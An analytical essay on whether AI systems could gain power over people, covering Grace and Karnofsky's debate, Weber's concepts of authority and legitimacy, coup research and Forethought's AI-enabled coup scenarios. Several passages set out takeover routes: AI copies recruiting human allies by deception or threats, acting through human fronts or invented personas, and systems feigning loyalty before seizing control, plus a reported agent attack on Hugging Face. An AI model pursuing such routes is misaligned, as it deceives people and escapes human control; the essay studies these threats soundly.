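# Could an AI hold power over people? Legitimacy, trust and accountability as resources it might lack

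## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could hold power over people depends partly on how capable it becomes and partly on what power requires. Human leaders seldom rule by intelligence alone. A prime minister holds an office that civil servants recognise and leads a party that expects something for its support. Voters can look up her record, and courts can try her if she breaks the law. An AI system starts with almost none of this. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much that matters. Some think a sufficiently capable system would acquire whatever it lacked, while others think people would have to grant it these things and might well refuse.

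### Intelligence as one source of power among several

Katja Grace (2022) sets out the sceptical position at length in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction). She writes that intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination, and AI systems are not guaranteed to have these in abundance. She knows of no reason to accept the x-risk case's assumption that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh any shortfall in the others.

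She supports this mainly by comparing a genius in the Stone Age with an average person in twenty-first-century America. The genius may struggle all day for a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from overseas. Most of the difference comes from knowledge that people have shared and saved up, and from banks, markets and messaging systems that let strangers coordinate. How much any one person can use these resources varies enormously, depending on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or make them president. If AI systems also get their power by dealing with society, that power will depend on their "affordances", meaning what other people permit and enable them to do.

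A person who sells skilled work can use the pay to gain influence, but Grace thinks it plausible that AI systems will earn no wages, since they need none to do the work, and that the proceeds will go to their owners. Lack of trust is another handicap, because an employer who cannot verify what a system values has a reason to prefer a person with ordinary software, at least where the gap in skill is small. Grace also doesn't expect one very clever machine to match an organisation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

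Grace also offers rough evidence from comparisons between people: those with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, and elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than their voters. This evidence is weak because income is a poor measure of power, and nearly everyone compared already has legal rights and can open a bank account. It therefore doesn't show how much a much larger difference in ability would matter. Grace anticipates part of this objection, replying that human ability already varies widely. In chess, she says, the gap between the best and worst players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and random moves. This is a fair point about the human range, but it doesn't establish what would happen beyond that range.

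She leaves open the possibility that AI systems could take power. She guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. In one future she sketches, they lack rights and positions and so gain power slowly, but might still take it in the long run if nothing else changes. In another, they own nothing and face general suspicion, yet speak so persuasively that people may hand them power willingly. She also thinks that systems with the combined capability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. She finds existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no good argument that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

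### The reply: recruits, earnings and copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the opposing case the same year in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will be no cleverer than people, but that a single system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would amount to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky takes the cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the system arrives around 2036. The copies could earn money from research, software or trading and spend it on more computers to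 run more copies. They could also win over human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and those allies could hold property for them.

In his essay, Karnofsky supposes that AI systems cooperate to try to overthrow humanity, and he defends only the claim that they could succeed. The number of copies follows from the cost estimates, but it doesn't follow that the copies would control what they earned, and Grace's point about wages applies here. But the copies weaken her point about the Manhattan Project, because they would form a workforce far larger than the project's. She allows for this when she writes that an AI should not be expected to match a society's achievements unless it is on the scale of a society.

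Much of the disagreement is about how hard these resources are to get. The AI systems in Karnofsky's account also need money, allies and property, and the property officially belongs to humans.

### Who holds each view now

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky repeated the claim that AI systems might take over without being smarter than people. By July 2025, when he recorded *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* for 80,000 Hours, he worked at the AI developer Anthropic. He has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, its president and a co-founder. In the 2025 recording, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in coordination between AI systems at different companies. He also said an AI could gain power without a visible struggle by being helpful, harming nobody and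 waiting while people put it in charge of more and more. This is much how Grace says an AI must get power, through affordances that people grant, and Karnofsky expects people to grant a great many.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is on the same side. Fortune (2026) reported his view that a "country of geniuses", his term for a large population of very capable AI systems, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He suggested that it could build robots or take over connected infrastructure if people refused to obey it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a much grimmer forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare objected that they had not settled whether a hostile AI would overthrow humanity.

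On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate than from a talent for scheming. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him authority. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training on tasks such as coding produces them. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. One reader replied that thousands of cooperating copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, which is Karnofsky's argument with specific skills named.

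The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a related case in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (October 2025), mainly about economic growth. An engineer had told an audience that advanced AI would bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama responds that engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in some places armed gangs profit from the shortage. He concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this and still have no way to overcome it. The example is good evidence that knowledge is not enough, but weaker evidence that the machine would have no way to succeed. Human politicians sometimes buy off or outmanoeuvre such opponents, and Fukuyama does not explain why a machine with money and allies could not.

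According to a summary by Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and think it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species. Kapoor applied this view to power in an episode of a Carnegie Endowment series, arguing that even capable systems require human and institutional choices before they can wield power.

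### Power, authority, legitimacy and accountability

These writers use "power" loosely, and stricter terms make the argument easier to follow. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922) supplies two of them in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. *Power* is the probability that someone in a social relationship can get their way despite resistance, whatever the reason. A landlord who raises the rent over the objections of a tenant with nowhere else to go has power. A *power resource* is anything that helps an actor gain or keep power, such as money, office or reputation.

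*Authority* is narrower than power. It is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command, as when a football referee shows a red card and the player leaves the pitch. Weber's own example is a large bank that can force smaller ones into a cartel. The bank has power over them, but it has authority only if they follow its orders because they are orders, regardless of content. By the same test, an AI system that shapes what people read or buy has influence, possibly a great deal, without having authority over anyone.

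*Legitimacy* here means the belief among the ruled that their ruler has a right to command. Drivers pull over when a police officer signals to them, but most would ignore the same signal from a stranger. Whether a government has legitimacy in this sense depends on what its people believe, not on whether it is just. Weber traces the belief to legal rules, tradition or a leader's exceptional qualities. He also warns that obedience doesn't always show this belief, since people may obey out of self-interest or because they have no acceptable alternative.

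*Accountability* means having to answer to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences. For example, the treasurer of a sports club presents the accounts to the members each year, and they can vote her out. An AI system can already produce reasons on request, but it is much less clear what would count as a consequence for it.

### Power to do things and power over people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power that discussions of AI takeover tend to conflate. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and technology are useful for almost any goal, so systems with goals will tend to seek them. This argument concerns power-to, which one party can gain without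 anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and her patients can also do more than before. So the claim that AI systems will gain power does not by itself imply that people will lose it.

Power over people need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He reserves *domination* for illegitimate power over others, using "illegitimate" as a moral term for, roughly, power that its holder can use against people's interests or without regard to them. His other forms of disempowerment are *incapacitation*, in which people lose the capacity to build decent lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

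Bales gives two reasons an AI system might want power over people: to use their labour, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons apply only within a certain range of ability. A weak system could not take control, while an extremely strong one would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Bales leaves open whether any system would fall within that range. Even one that did might do better by trading than by using force, because force invites retaliation and people would have their own AI systems to help them. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

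If he is right about trade, the resources on Grace's list matter more, because an AI system that tried to get what it wanted by paying and bargaining would need money and a reputation for keeping its word. These resources matter least for a system so strong that it does not need people.

### Seizing power and holding it

A small group of soldiers can seize a presidential palace overnight, but to govern they need clerks, tax collectors and police officers who turn up for work. Weber observed that ruling many people normally requires a reliable staff, and that a staff bound to its chief by material interest alone is relatively unstable. Rulers therefore also try to cultivate a belief in their legitimacy.

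This explains some of the disagreement between the two camps. Karnofsky's 2022 essay is mostly about seizing power, and he defines defeat as people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Patel describes how leaders keep millions of people cooperating. Both could be right. Weber's reasoning would also change if machines did the work of the staff.

### Four ways of closing a gap

An AI system that lacks a power resource might make up for the lack in four ways. People might *grant* it the resource, or the system might *earn* it. It might *simulate* the resource through a persona (a named character under which it acts) or a human front (a person who acts, signs or speaks for it). Or it might make the resource *unnecessary* by replacing the people whose consent it would otherwise need.

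An AI system could gain the authority to approve a company's payments in several ways. The board could delegate it by a formal vote. The staff could, without a vote, get used to following the system's advice because it had usually been right. The system could send instructions in the name of a finance director who does not exist. Or the company could automate its payments so fully that no clerk remained to refuse one. Karnofsky's patient, helpful AI takes the first two routes. The human allies who hold property for his AI copies are a human front, like the invented finance director. Amodei's robots are an example of the last route.

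When assessing a particular system, the order of the checks matters because an early answer can make later ones irrelevant. It makes sense to ask first whether the power in question needs legitimacy at all. If it does, the next questions are why people might accept an AI's right to command, what the public thinks of the idea, and whether good results alone could win acceptance. Trust comes next, particularly whether anyone can rely on a promise from a party with nothing to lose. The law determines what an AI system can own and sign, which affects whether it could pay supporters, though loyalty might partly replace pay. Pretence comes late because it matters mainly where an AI fails to gain power openly. The questions then are whether an AI could pass as a person, whether it would need a face, a body or human deputies, and how far trust would fall once people learned what they had been dealing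 with.

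## Deciding whether seizing or holding power needs legitimacy

A ruler, whether human or AI, who could make people obey regardless of their beliefs would not need legitimacy. Political thinkers have long doubted that any ruler can do this. But the beliefs that keep rulers in power are often about something other than their right to rule, and a future ruler with machines might need far fewer people than past rulers did.

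### Why rulers depend on what people believe

The philosopher David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* gives the classic argument that rulers depend on opinion. The governed always outnumber their governors, so force is on their side, and rulers have only opinion to support them. Hume allowed that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but the emperor still had to win over his own guards, because one man can control only a few people by his own strength.

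Hume's "opinion" included legitimacy, or belief in the ruler's right to command, and the belief that the present government serves people about as well as any other they could easily get. He also saw that people who hate a tyrant may obey him because they suppose that everyone else will. So Hume's argument shows that rulers need cooperation, but not that they need legitimacy in particular. Weber's warning about staff who serve only for material gain gives slightly more support to the claim that rulers need legitimacy.

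Mass refusal to cooperate can bring a ruler down, but many rulers have survived it. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people from more walks of life, which makes soldiers and police less willing to act against them. Because the comparison was not an experiment, the difference may partly reflect organisers choosing peaceful methods where a government already looked weak. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that nonviolent campaigns had become less successful, with only about a third of those since 2010 succeeding.

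### Legitimacy as a label for several mechanisms

The political scientist Xavier Marquez thinks legitimacy explains very little about political order. In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2015), he argues that explanations based on it conceal very different, and often inconsistent, accounts of why people obey. He suggests that social scientists drop the concept and describe the particular mechanisms that produce obedience in each setting.

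An observer who sees only that a shopkeeper pays her taxes cannot tell why she does. She may fear the inspector or pay out of habit. The government may be her best customer. She may expect all the other shopkeepers to pay and see no point in standing out, or she may believe that the government has a right to the money.

The mechanisms differ in what they require, which matters a great deal for an AI system. Fear requires someone or something to punish people, payment requires money, and habit requires time. Coordination requires only that people expect one another to go along. An AI that nobody thought had a right to rule might still be able to use some of these mechanisms. But Marquez's proposal still leaves belief in a right to rule as one of the mechanisms, and some attempts to seize power have failed because of that belief.

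### How officers choose sides in a coup

Military coups help distinguish these mechanisms because officers have to choose quickly and the historical record is long. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana. He treats a coup as a *coordination game*. The political science website Good Authority, in its review of the book, explains this as a situation in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing. Singh rejects the views that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

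Suppose a colonel hears that soldiers have taken the radio station, but he doesn't know how many units have joined them. If he backs the losing side, he may be imprisoned or shot, and if he resists, he may have to order his men to fire on other soldiers. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge, reports that Singh's interviewees said officers would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. So the colonel and the other commanders try to predict what each other will do. The plotters' best move is to announce that the matter is already settled and the army is behind them. If enough commanders believe this, they join, and the announcement becomes true. Sutton's book review *Seizing Power* (2016) reports that Singh calls this technique "making a fact".

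The technique also works against plotters. In August 1991, the Soviet plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts from Singh's book that Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

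Singh concludes that the public hardly matters in military coups. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes him as finding no reason to believe that coups fail more often when the populace opposes them. Democracies, which many scholars presume to be more legitimate, were no less likely to face a coup attempt.

### A small game with payoffs

Rabinowitz notes that Singh builds his theory on a standard game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. In a version with invented numbers, two colonels each command a garrison near the capital, and each must back either the government or the plotters. The first colonel prefers the government and the second prefers the plotters. If they choose different sides, their men fight and both colonels get nothing. The first number in each cell is the first colonel's payoff.

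| | Second colonel backs the government | Second colonel backs the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| **First colonel backs the government** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First colonel backs the plotters** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Let *q* be the first colonel's estimate of the chance that the second will back the plotters. His expected payoff is 3(1 − *q*) from backing the government and 2*q* from backing the plotters, so he does better by backing the plotters when *q* is above 0.6. He stays loyal if his estimate is 0.5, but joins a coup that he dislikes if a confident broadcast raises it to 0.7.

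Belief in a government's right to rule can be included in the same calculation. Suppose the first colonel is so devoted to the government that its survival is worth 12 to him instead of 3. He will change sides only if *q* is above 12/14, or about 86 per cent. Legitimacy makes him harder to win over, though he could still change sides. It also lowers *q*, because a colonel who knows that his colleagues revere the government will be slow to believe they have deserted it.

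This helps explain the cases that Orbach brings against Singh. In February 1936, junior officers in Tokyo assassinated several leaders and occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to put down the uprising and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. After that, nobody who mattered could support the rebels. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but the claim didn't sound credible while Hitler was alive. Both plots ended as a coordination theory would predict, with officers deserting the side they expected to lose. They expected it to lose because they knew what other soldiers believed about the ruler's right to command.

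Singh's sample starts in 1950, so it leaves these cases out, and Orbach points out that seven of the eight coups Singh examines closely are from Ghana. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey poses a different kind of problem. The plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

### Success rates and what they measure

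If coups depend on making victory look certain, senior officers should succeed at them more often, and they do. Almost 70 per cent of coup attempts by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40 per cent of those by majors and colonels and under 30 per cent of those by the lowest ranks, according to Singh's figures as reported in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018).

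*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar gap with newer data. It counted 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and all other officers in 29 per cent. The paper groups officers by political position, not by rank alone. Gamal Abdel Nasser was only a colonel when he moved against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but he counts as an insider because he already sat in the ruling junta.

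Sutton objects that higher rank might simply mean more hard power. That is possible, but majors and colonels usually command the fighting units directly, and they do worse than generals.

Capozza (2026) offers a different explanation in *When Coups Win*, arguing that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore reflects their own balance of risk and reward, and is little evidence about the governments they attack. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a plotter gains *G* from success, loses *L* from failure, and puts the chance of success at *p*. Acting is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If plotters act as soon as *p* reaches that level, coups will succeed about that often, which is half the time when the gain and the loss are equal.

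On this simple version, the figures from Albrecht and colleagues would mean that insiders count failure as about 3.2 times as bad as success is good, and outsiders as only about 0.4 times as bad. That order is believable, since a defence minister already has a lot to lose and not much further to rise, whereas a captain could become president. But then the gap between 76 and 29 per cent doesn't measure how much a general's rank is worth, because some of it may come from generals waiting for better odds. Singh's account and Capozza's are compatible, as one is about where the odds come from and the other about when people act on them.

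Capozza also holds that the success rate is near one-half and barely changes as attempts become rarer. Across the six datasets that Albrecht and colleagues compare, the overall rate runs from about 40 to 51 per cent, close to Capozza's figure. The trend is less clear. Pew Research Center (2017) reported that only a quarter of the 24 attempts so far that decade had succeeded. If the true rate were one-half, a result that low would occur by chance about once in ninety times. But the political scientist Jonathan Powell and his co-author found in 2011 that the rate was rising, according to Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful*. The model itself has had little testing against events, as researchers have seldom applied coordination models of this family to real data, according to *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026).

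The formula implies that an AI system with little to lose from failure would act even when its odds were poor, so most of its attempts would fail. Those failures would be weak evidence about what a better-prepared attempt could do.

### What rank supplies and an AI would lack

A general who announces a coup can give orders through the normal chain of command, and Hale observes that mid-level officers then simply carry them out. The general also has contacts who can confirm his story, and his claim that the army is with him is plausible because part of it already answers to him. Powell and Thyne (2011) count an attempt as a coup only if the plotters are elites within the state apparatus. Such elites sometimes need no force. President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines fell in 2001 after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's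 *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

Officers who heard an AI system's proclamation would still ask which units it commanded, even if it might be better written than any colonel's, and they would have no reason to expect one another to follow a computer program. The hundreds of millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes would also count for very little in a coup if they were all in data centres with no weapons under their control. In Capozza's model, weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra people without these add nothing.

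The gap is narrower where an army has already put AI systems into its chain of command, or where a general acts as a front for an AI. An AI might also do well in the contest over information. Orbach expects that in future coups neither side will be able to silence the other, so each will have to win allies in the media and discredit its rival's news. Defenders could also use AI for the same purposes.

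All of this concerns the first few days after a coup. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, and Albrecht and colleagues require ten, so neither definition shows whether anyone paid taxes to the new rulers a year later.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Hume's argument depends on the ruler having only one body. Many copies of an AI system can run at once, and if those copies operated weapons, offices and factories, a ruler might no longer have to win over any guards.

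*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, develops this possibility. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that surpassed human experts and could control robots might replace all three, and their makers could train them to obey one person. Strikes would lose their force because machines would do the strikers' jobs. Eventually the new ruler could do without even the people who helped in the coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the machines would not have to outnumber the whole army.

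In most of these scenarios the ruler is a human, perhaps a president or the head of an AI company, and the AI obeys. But Forethought also considers a leader who stages a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. The AI would then need no legitimacy of its own, because it would have relied first on the leader's authority and then on its control of the machinery.

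Copies of one system could be one another's supporters, which would change the colonels' game. The first colonel has to guess what the second will do. A copy can predict much better what another copy with the same training will do, so the copies may not need a broadcast to coordinate. But predicting each other would not make them loyal, and copies with different instructions or information could reach different decisions. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, many of them acted together, but others running at the same time did not join in.

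### Losing influence without a coup

AI could also make people's consent unnecessary without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests largely because they need human beings. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and their power to withhold their labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, even if no AI system wanted power or plotted with others.

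Some historical evidence supports this. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why elites gave ordinary people the vote. One is that rulers needed large armies and higher taxes to pay for wars and offered political rights in return, which would explain why most European universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Another is that industrialists came to need educated workers. Von Knebel is less convinced that rulers gave way because they feared armed citizens, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic.

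Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, concludes that capable AI and humanoid robots would break a mutual dependence between elites and everyone else that has lasted throughout history. He presents the worst version of this as unlikely.

The evidence about the past is stronger than the predictions drawn from it. A need for soldiers may explain why a parliament widened the vote in 1918, but it doesn't follow that a later parliament would narrow it once drones had replaced the soldiers. By then people would have courts, parties and a habit of voting, and politicians would owe their seats to those voters. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections would weaken together, because companies that grew rich from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

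### The need for permission, supplies and repair

People currently decide whether machines replace people. Generals must buy the autonomous weapons, ministers must approve the software, and engineers must install it. Forethought concedes that the risks it describes depend on AI far more advanced than today's, and that two of the three main ones also depend on institutions such as armies and governments using AI systems. It also expects pressure to make those systems follow the law. This route to power therefore still needs consent, but at an early stage, when people can still refuse.

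People may not realise how much power they are agreeing to give AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. Thousands of managers might each hand a small decision to AI for a sensible reason, without anyone ever voting on how much they hand over in total.

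An AI in power would also need its hardware maintained, since data centres need electricity, cooling and new chips, and robots need fuel and spare parts. Carvalho notes that AI differs from earlier machinery partly in automating cognitive rather than physical tasks. As long as that remains so, an AI that can run a ministry still depends on people to repair an electrical transformer. Forethought assumes that robots will close this gap, and cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1. It accepts that building robots able to match people at every task would take significant technical progress.

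An AI ruler could depend on electricians without depending on their approval, however, because they might keep working for the wages or out of fear of punishment. If they wanted to strike, each of them, like the colonels, would have to believe that enough of the others would join. The AI would need to give them reasons to keep working, and belief in its right to rule is only one possible reason. That belief would be useful, because people who think an order is rightful need less watching.

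### Whose consent, and when

An assessor can start by listing the people who could block a given route to power, then work out when they would lose that ability. The table does this for the main routes.

| Route | Whose cooperation it needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coup through an existing army | Commanders with troops near the centre of government | The first hours and days |
| Rule through human staff | Soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers | For as long as the rule lasts |
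| Appointment or delegation | Whoever can lawfully confer the post, and the people who must then follow its orders | Before the handover, then continuously |
| Replacement of staff by machines | The people who approve, build and install the machines, then those who supply and repair them | Before deployment, then until machines can do the supply and repair |
| Gradual dependence on AI | Many managers, officials, customers and voters, each for a small part | Over years, until reversal becomes too costly |

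The next step is to ask why each group would cooperate. If fear, pay or the expectation that others will cooperate would be enough, the AI can do without legitimacy on that route, at least for a time. Appointment needs legitimacy most, because an appointed AI relies on people accepting that the office gives it a right to command. Rule through human staff needs more legitimacy the longer it lasts and the harder the staff are to monitor. A coup needs the least, but it requires a standing among officers that no AI system now has. Where machines replace the staff, the assessor should examine the period before deployment most closely, because the people who could refuse may not be needed afterwards.

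## Applying Weber's three kinds of authority to AI systems

An appointed AI would depend on people believing that it has a right to command. Weber sorted the forms this belief can take by the claim a ruler makes, because he thought the claim also shapes the ruler's staff and the way the ruler gives orders. He called these forms pure types and expected real cases to mix them. A president, for example, may hold a lawful office, come from an old political family and have a devoted personal following.

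| Type | What followers believe | Who carries out the orders | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional** | Ancient custom is sacred and gives this person their status | Relatives, dependants and people of privileged rank | The ruler oversteps the custom that binds rulers too |
| **Charismatic** | This person has extraordinary gifts, and followers have a duty to recognise them | Disciples whom the leader calls, without salary or career | The gifts stop showing, above all when followers stop benefiting |
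| **Legal-rational** | The rules are valid and give the holder of this office the right to command | Trained officials with fixed duties, salaries and promotion | The order falls outside the office, or the holder took office unlawfully |

### Custom and the newcomer

A village headman can settle a boundary dispute because headmen always have. The villagers owe obedience to him personally, within limits that custom sets. An AI system has no predecessors in such a post and no inherited status. The Japanese emperor who ended the mutiny of 1936 had a standing that his officers had known since childhood, and engineers cannot build that kind of standing into an AI system.

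An AI could still tell people what custom requires. Suppose a village council gives a system two centuries of rulings and asks how earlier headmen dealt with a stream that changed course. The system might give a more accurate account of the precedents than any elder could. The villagers would follow its answer out of respect for the precedents and the council, much as they might accept a document from a good archive. The system could gain a lot of influence this way, especially if nobody else could check the precedents. But if the council stopped consulting it, nobody would owe it obedience.

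Weber separates tradition from *discipline*, his term for prompt, automatic obedience that comes from habit. People already often obey machines this way. The legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago. Drivers stop at a red light without revering it. People whose grandparents had obeyed a machine might come to see obeying it as sacred, but until then the machine would need some other basis for its authority. Developers also replace their models often, so any reverence would have to attach to the position a model holds and pass to the next model.

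### Extraordinary gifts and continuing proof

Charisma, in Weber's sense, is a quality that sets one person apart, so that others treat them as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. The definition doesn't require the powers to be real. Weber lists Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that he may have been a sophisticated swindler. By that standard, an AI would need followers who recognised its gifts and felt that they ought to, but it would not need to be sincere or have any inner life. It would also have to keep proving its gifts. Weber gives the example of China, where a drought or a lost war could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

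Gladden, in *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’* (2014), argued that robots could meet these conditions. He starts from a standard list of six sources of social power and picks the one that looks hardest for a machine. This is *referent power*, which leaders have when people admire them, identify with them or want their approval. He then describes three kinds of robot that might have it:

- A saintly robot would win followers by its superior morality, perhaps by sacrificing itself for them. Gladden thinks some people would prefer it to human leaders, given their record of nepotism, corruption and war.
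- A superintelligent robot would fascinate people with knowledge they could not grasp. The attraction would have to be emotional, since a machine that people consulted only because it was useful would have expert power.
- A seductive robot would rely on charm and romantic attraction.

Gladden expects obedience to such a leader to grow through many small acts rather than a deliberate choice, much as people came to answer work email at night. He thinks they would notice only afterwards that they were obeying.

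His evidence is thin. Most of his robot leaders are fictional, including the starship Minds of Iain Banks's novels and the robot Maria, who incites the workers to revolt in the film *Metropolis*. These examples show that audiences can imagine following a machine. He also discusses machines that people do obey, such as the recorded voice telling subway passengers to stand clear of the doors, but concedes that they only extend the power of the people who installed them.

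The gradual, unnoticed obedience he predicts also fits Weber's account of habit better than his account of charisma. Weber's disciples know whom they are following, and they have broken with their everyday routine to answer a call, out of enthusiasm or despair. An employee who drifts into answering email at midnight has not made such a break or knowingly followed anyone.

Gladden also suggests that a mind sophisticated enough to inspire devotion might lose the desire to lead people, or even the ability to talk to them. He leaves this open, but suggests that some less advanced robots might stay behind as leaders and companions.

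A more immediate difficulty is that charisma depends on rarity, and a gift that anyone can reach through a phone soon stops seeming extraordinary. Weber adds that when two charismatic leaders conflict, only one can be right, so rival systems that gave different answers with equal confidence would undermine each other. Still, a very capable system might prove its gifts more reliably than any prophet, by curing diseases or solving problems that no one else could. People could use such a system without being devoted to it, though, and those who are devoted to a chatbot may not treat it as a leader.

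### Offices, appointments and reasons

Legal-rational authority looks like a better match for a machine. Under it, people obey impersonal rules, and the person giving an order matters only as an office-holder. A tax inspector, for example, may demand a company's accounts but has no right to borrow the owner's car. An AI system with a fixed list of tasks and no family to favour seems well suited to such a role.

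Weber's rational type of authority rests on valid rules that give someone the right to command. Engel instead summarises it as government that solves real social problems. By that summary, an AI system that ran the hospitals well would gain this kind of authority through its results, whereas on Weber's definition it would have none until such rules authorised it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for confusing competence with the right to command. For example, a patient may accept that her surgeon knows far more than she does and still decide for herself whether to have the operation.

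The rules usually require a lawful appointment. Engel explains that German constitutional law requires a chain of appointment starting with the voters. They elect parliament, parliament puts the government in office, and the government consents to the appointment of officials who exercise public power. Any interference with freedom or property also needs a statute behind it. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated powers, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. An AI might exercise public power under that exception, but human lawmakers would still have to allow it.

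Citizens may value this chain mainly for the results it gets them. Engel and two colleagues ran an experiment in which participants earned money from a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. Participants could pay to have a say in who received the money, instead of leaving it to chance. The more influence they had, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most also expected, correctly, that they would find other people's choices acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say to get the result they preferred. Voters who think the same way might give up their say if an AI delivered that result, although a tax game played mostly by students is weak evidence about how people would treat a government.

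An office also comes with duties to the people under it. Gilad Abiri's main argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is that performing well does not authorise an AI system to govern people. Research on human authorities has found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they are given reasons and treated with respect. They also want to know who made the rule and how to challenge it. Abiri warns that rule by algorithm becomes "governance by no one" without reasons, an identifiable author and genuine review of decisions.

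Abiri applies this to companies as well as states. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, publishes reasoned opinions. He thinks such procedures may justify how a platform uses its power but cannot explain why it should hold that power.

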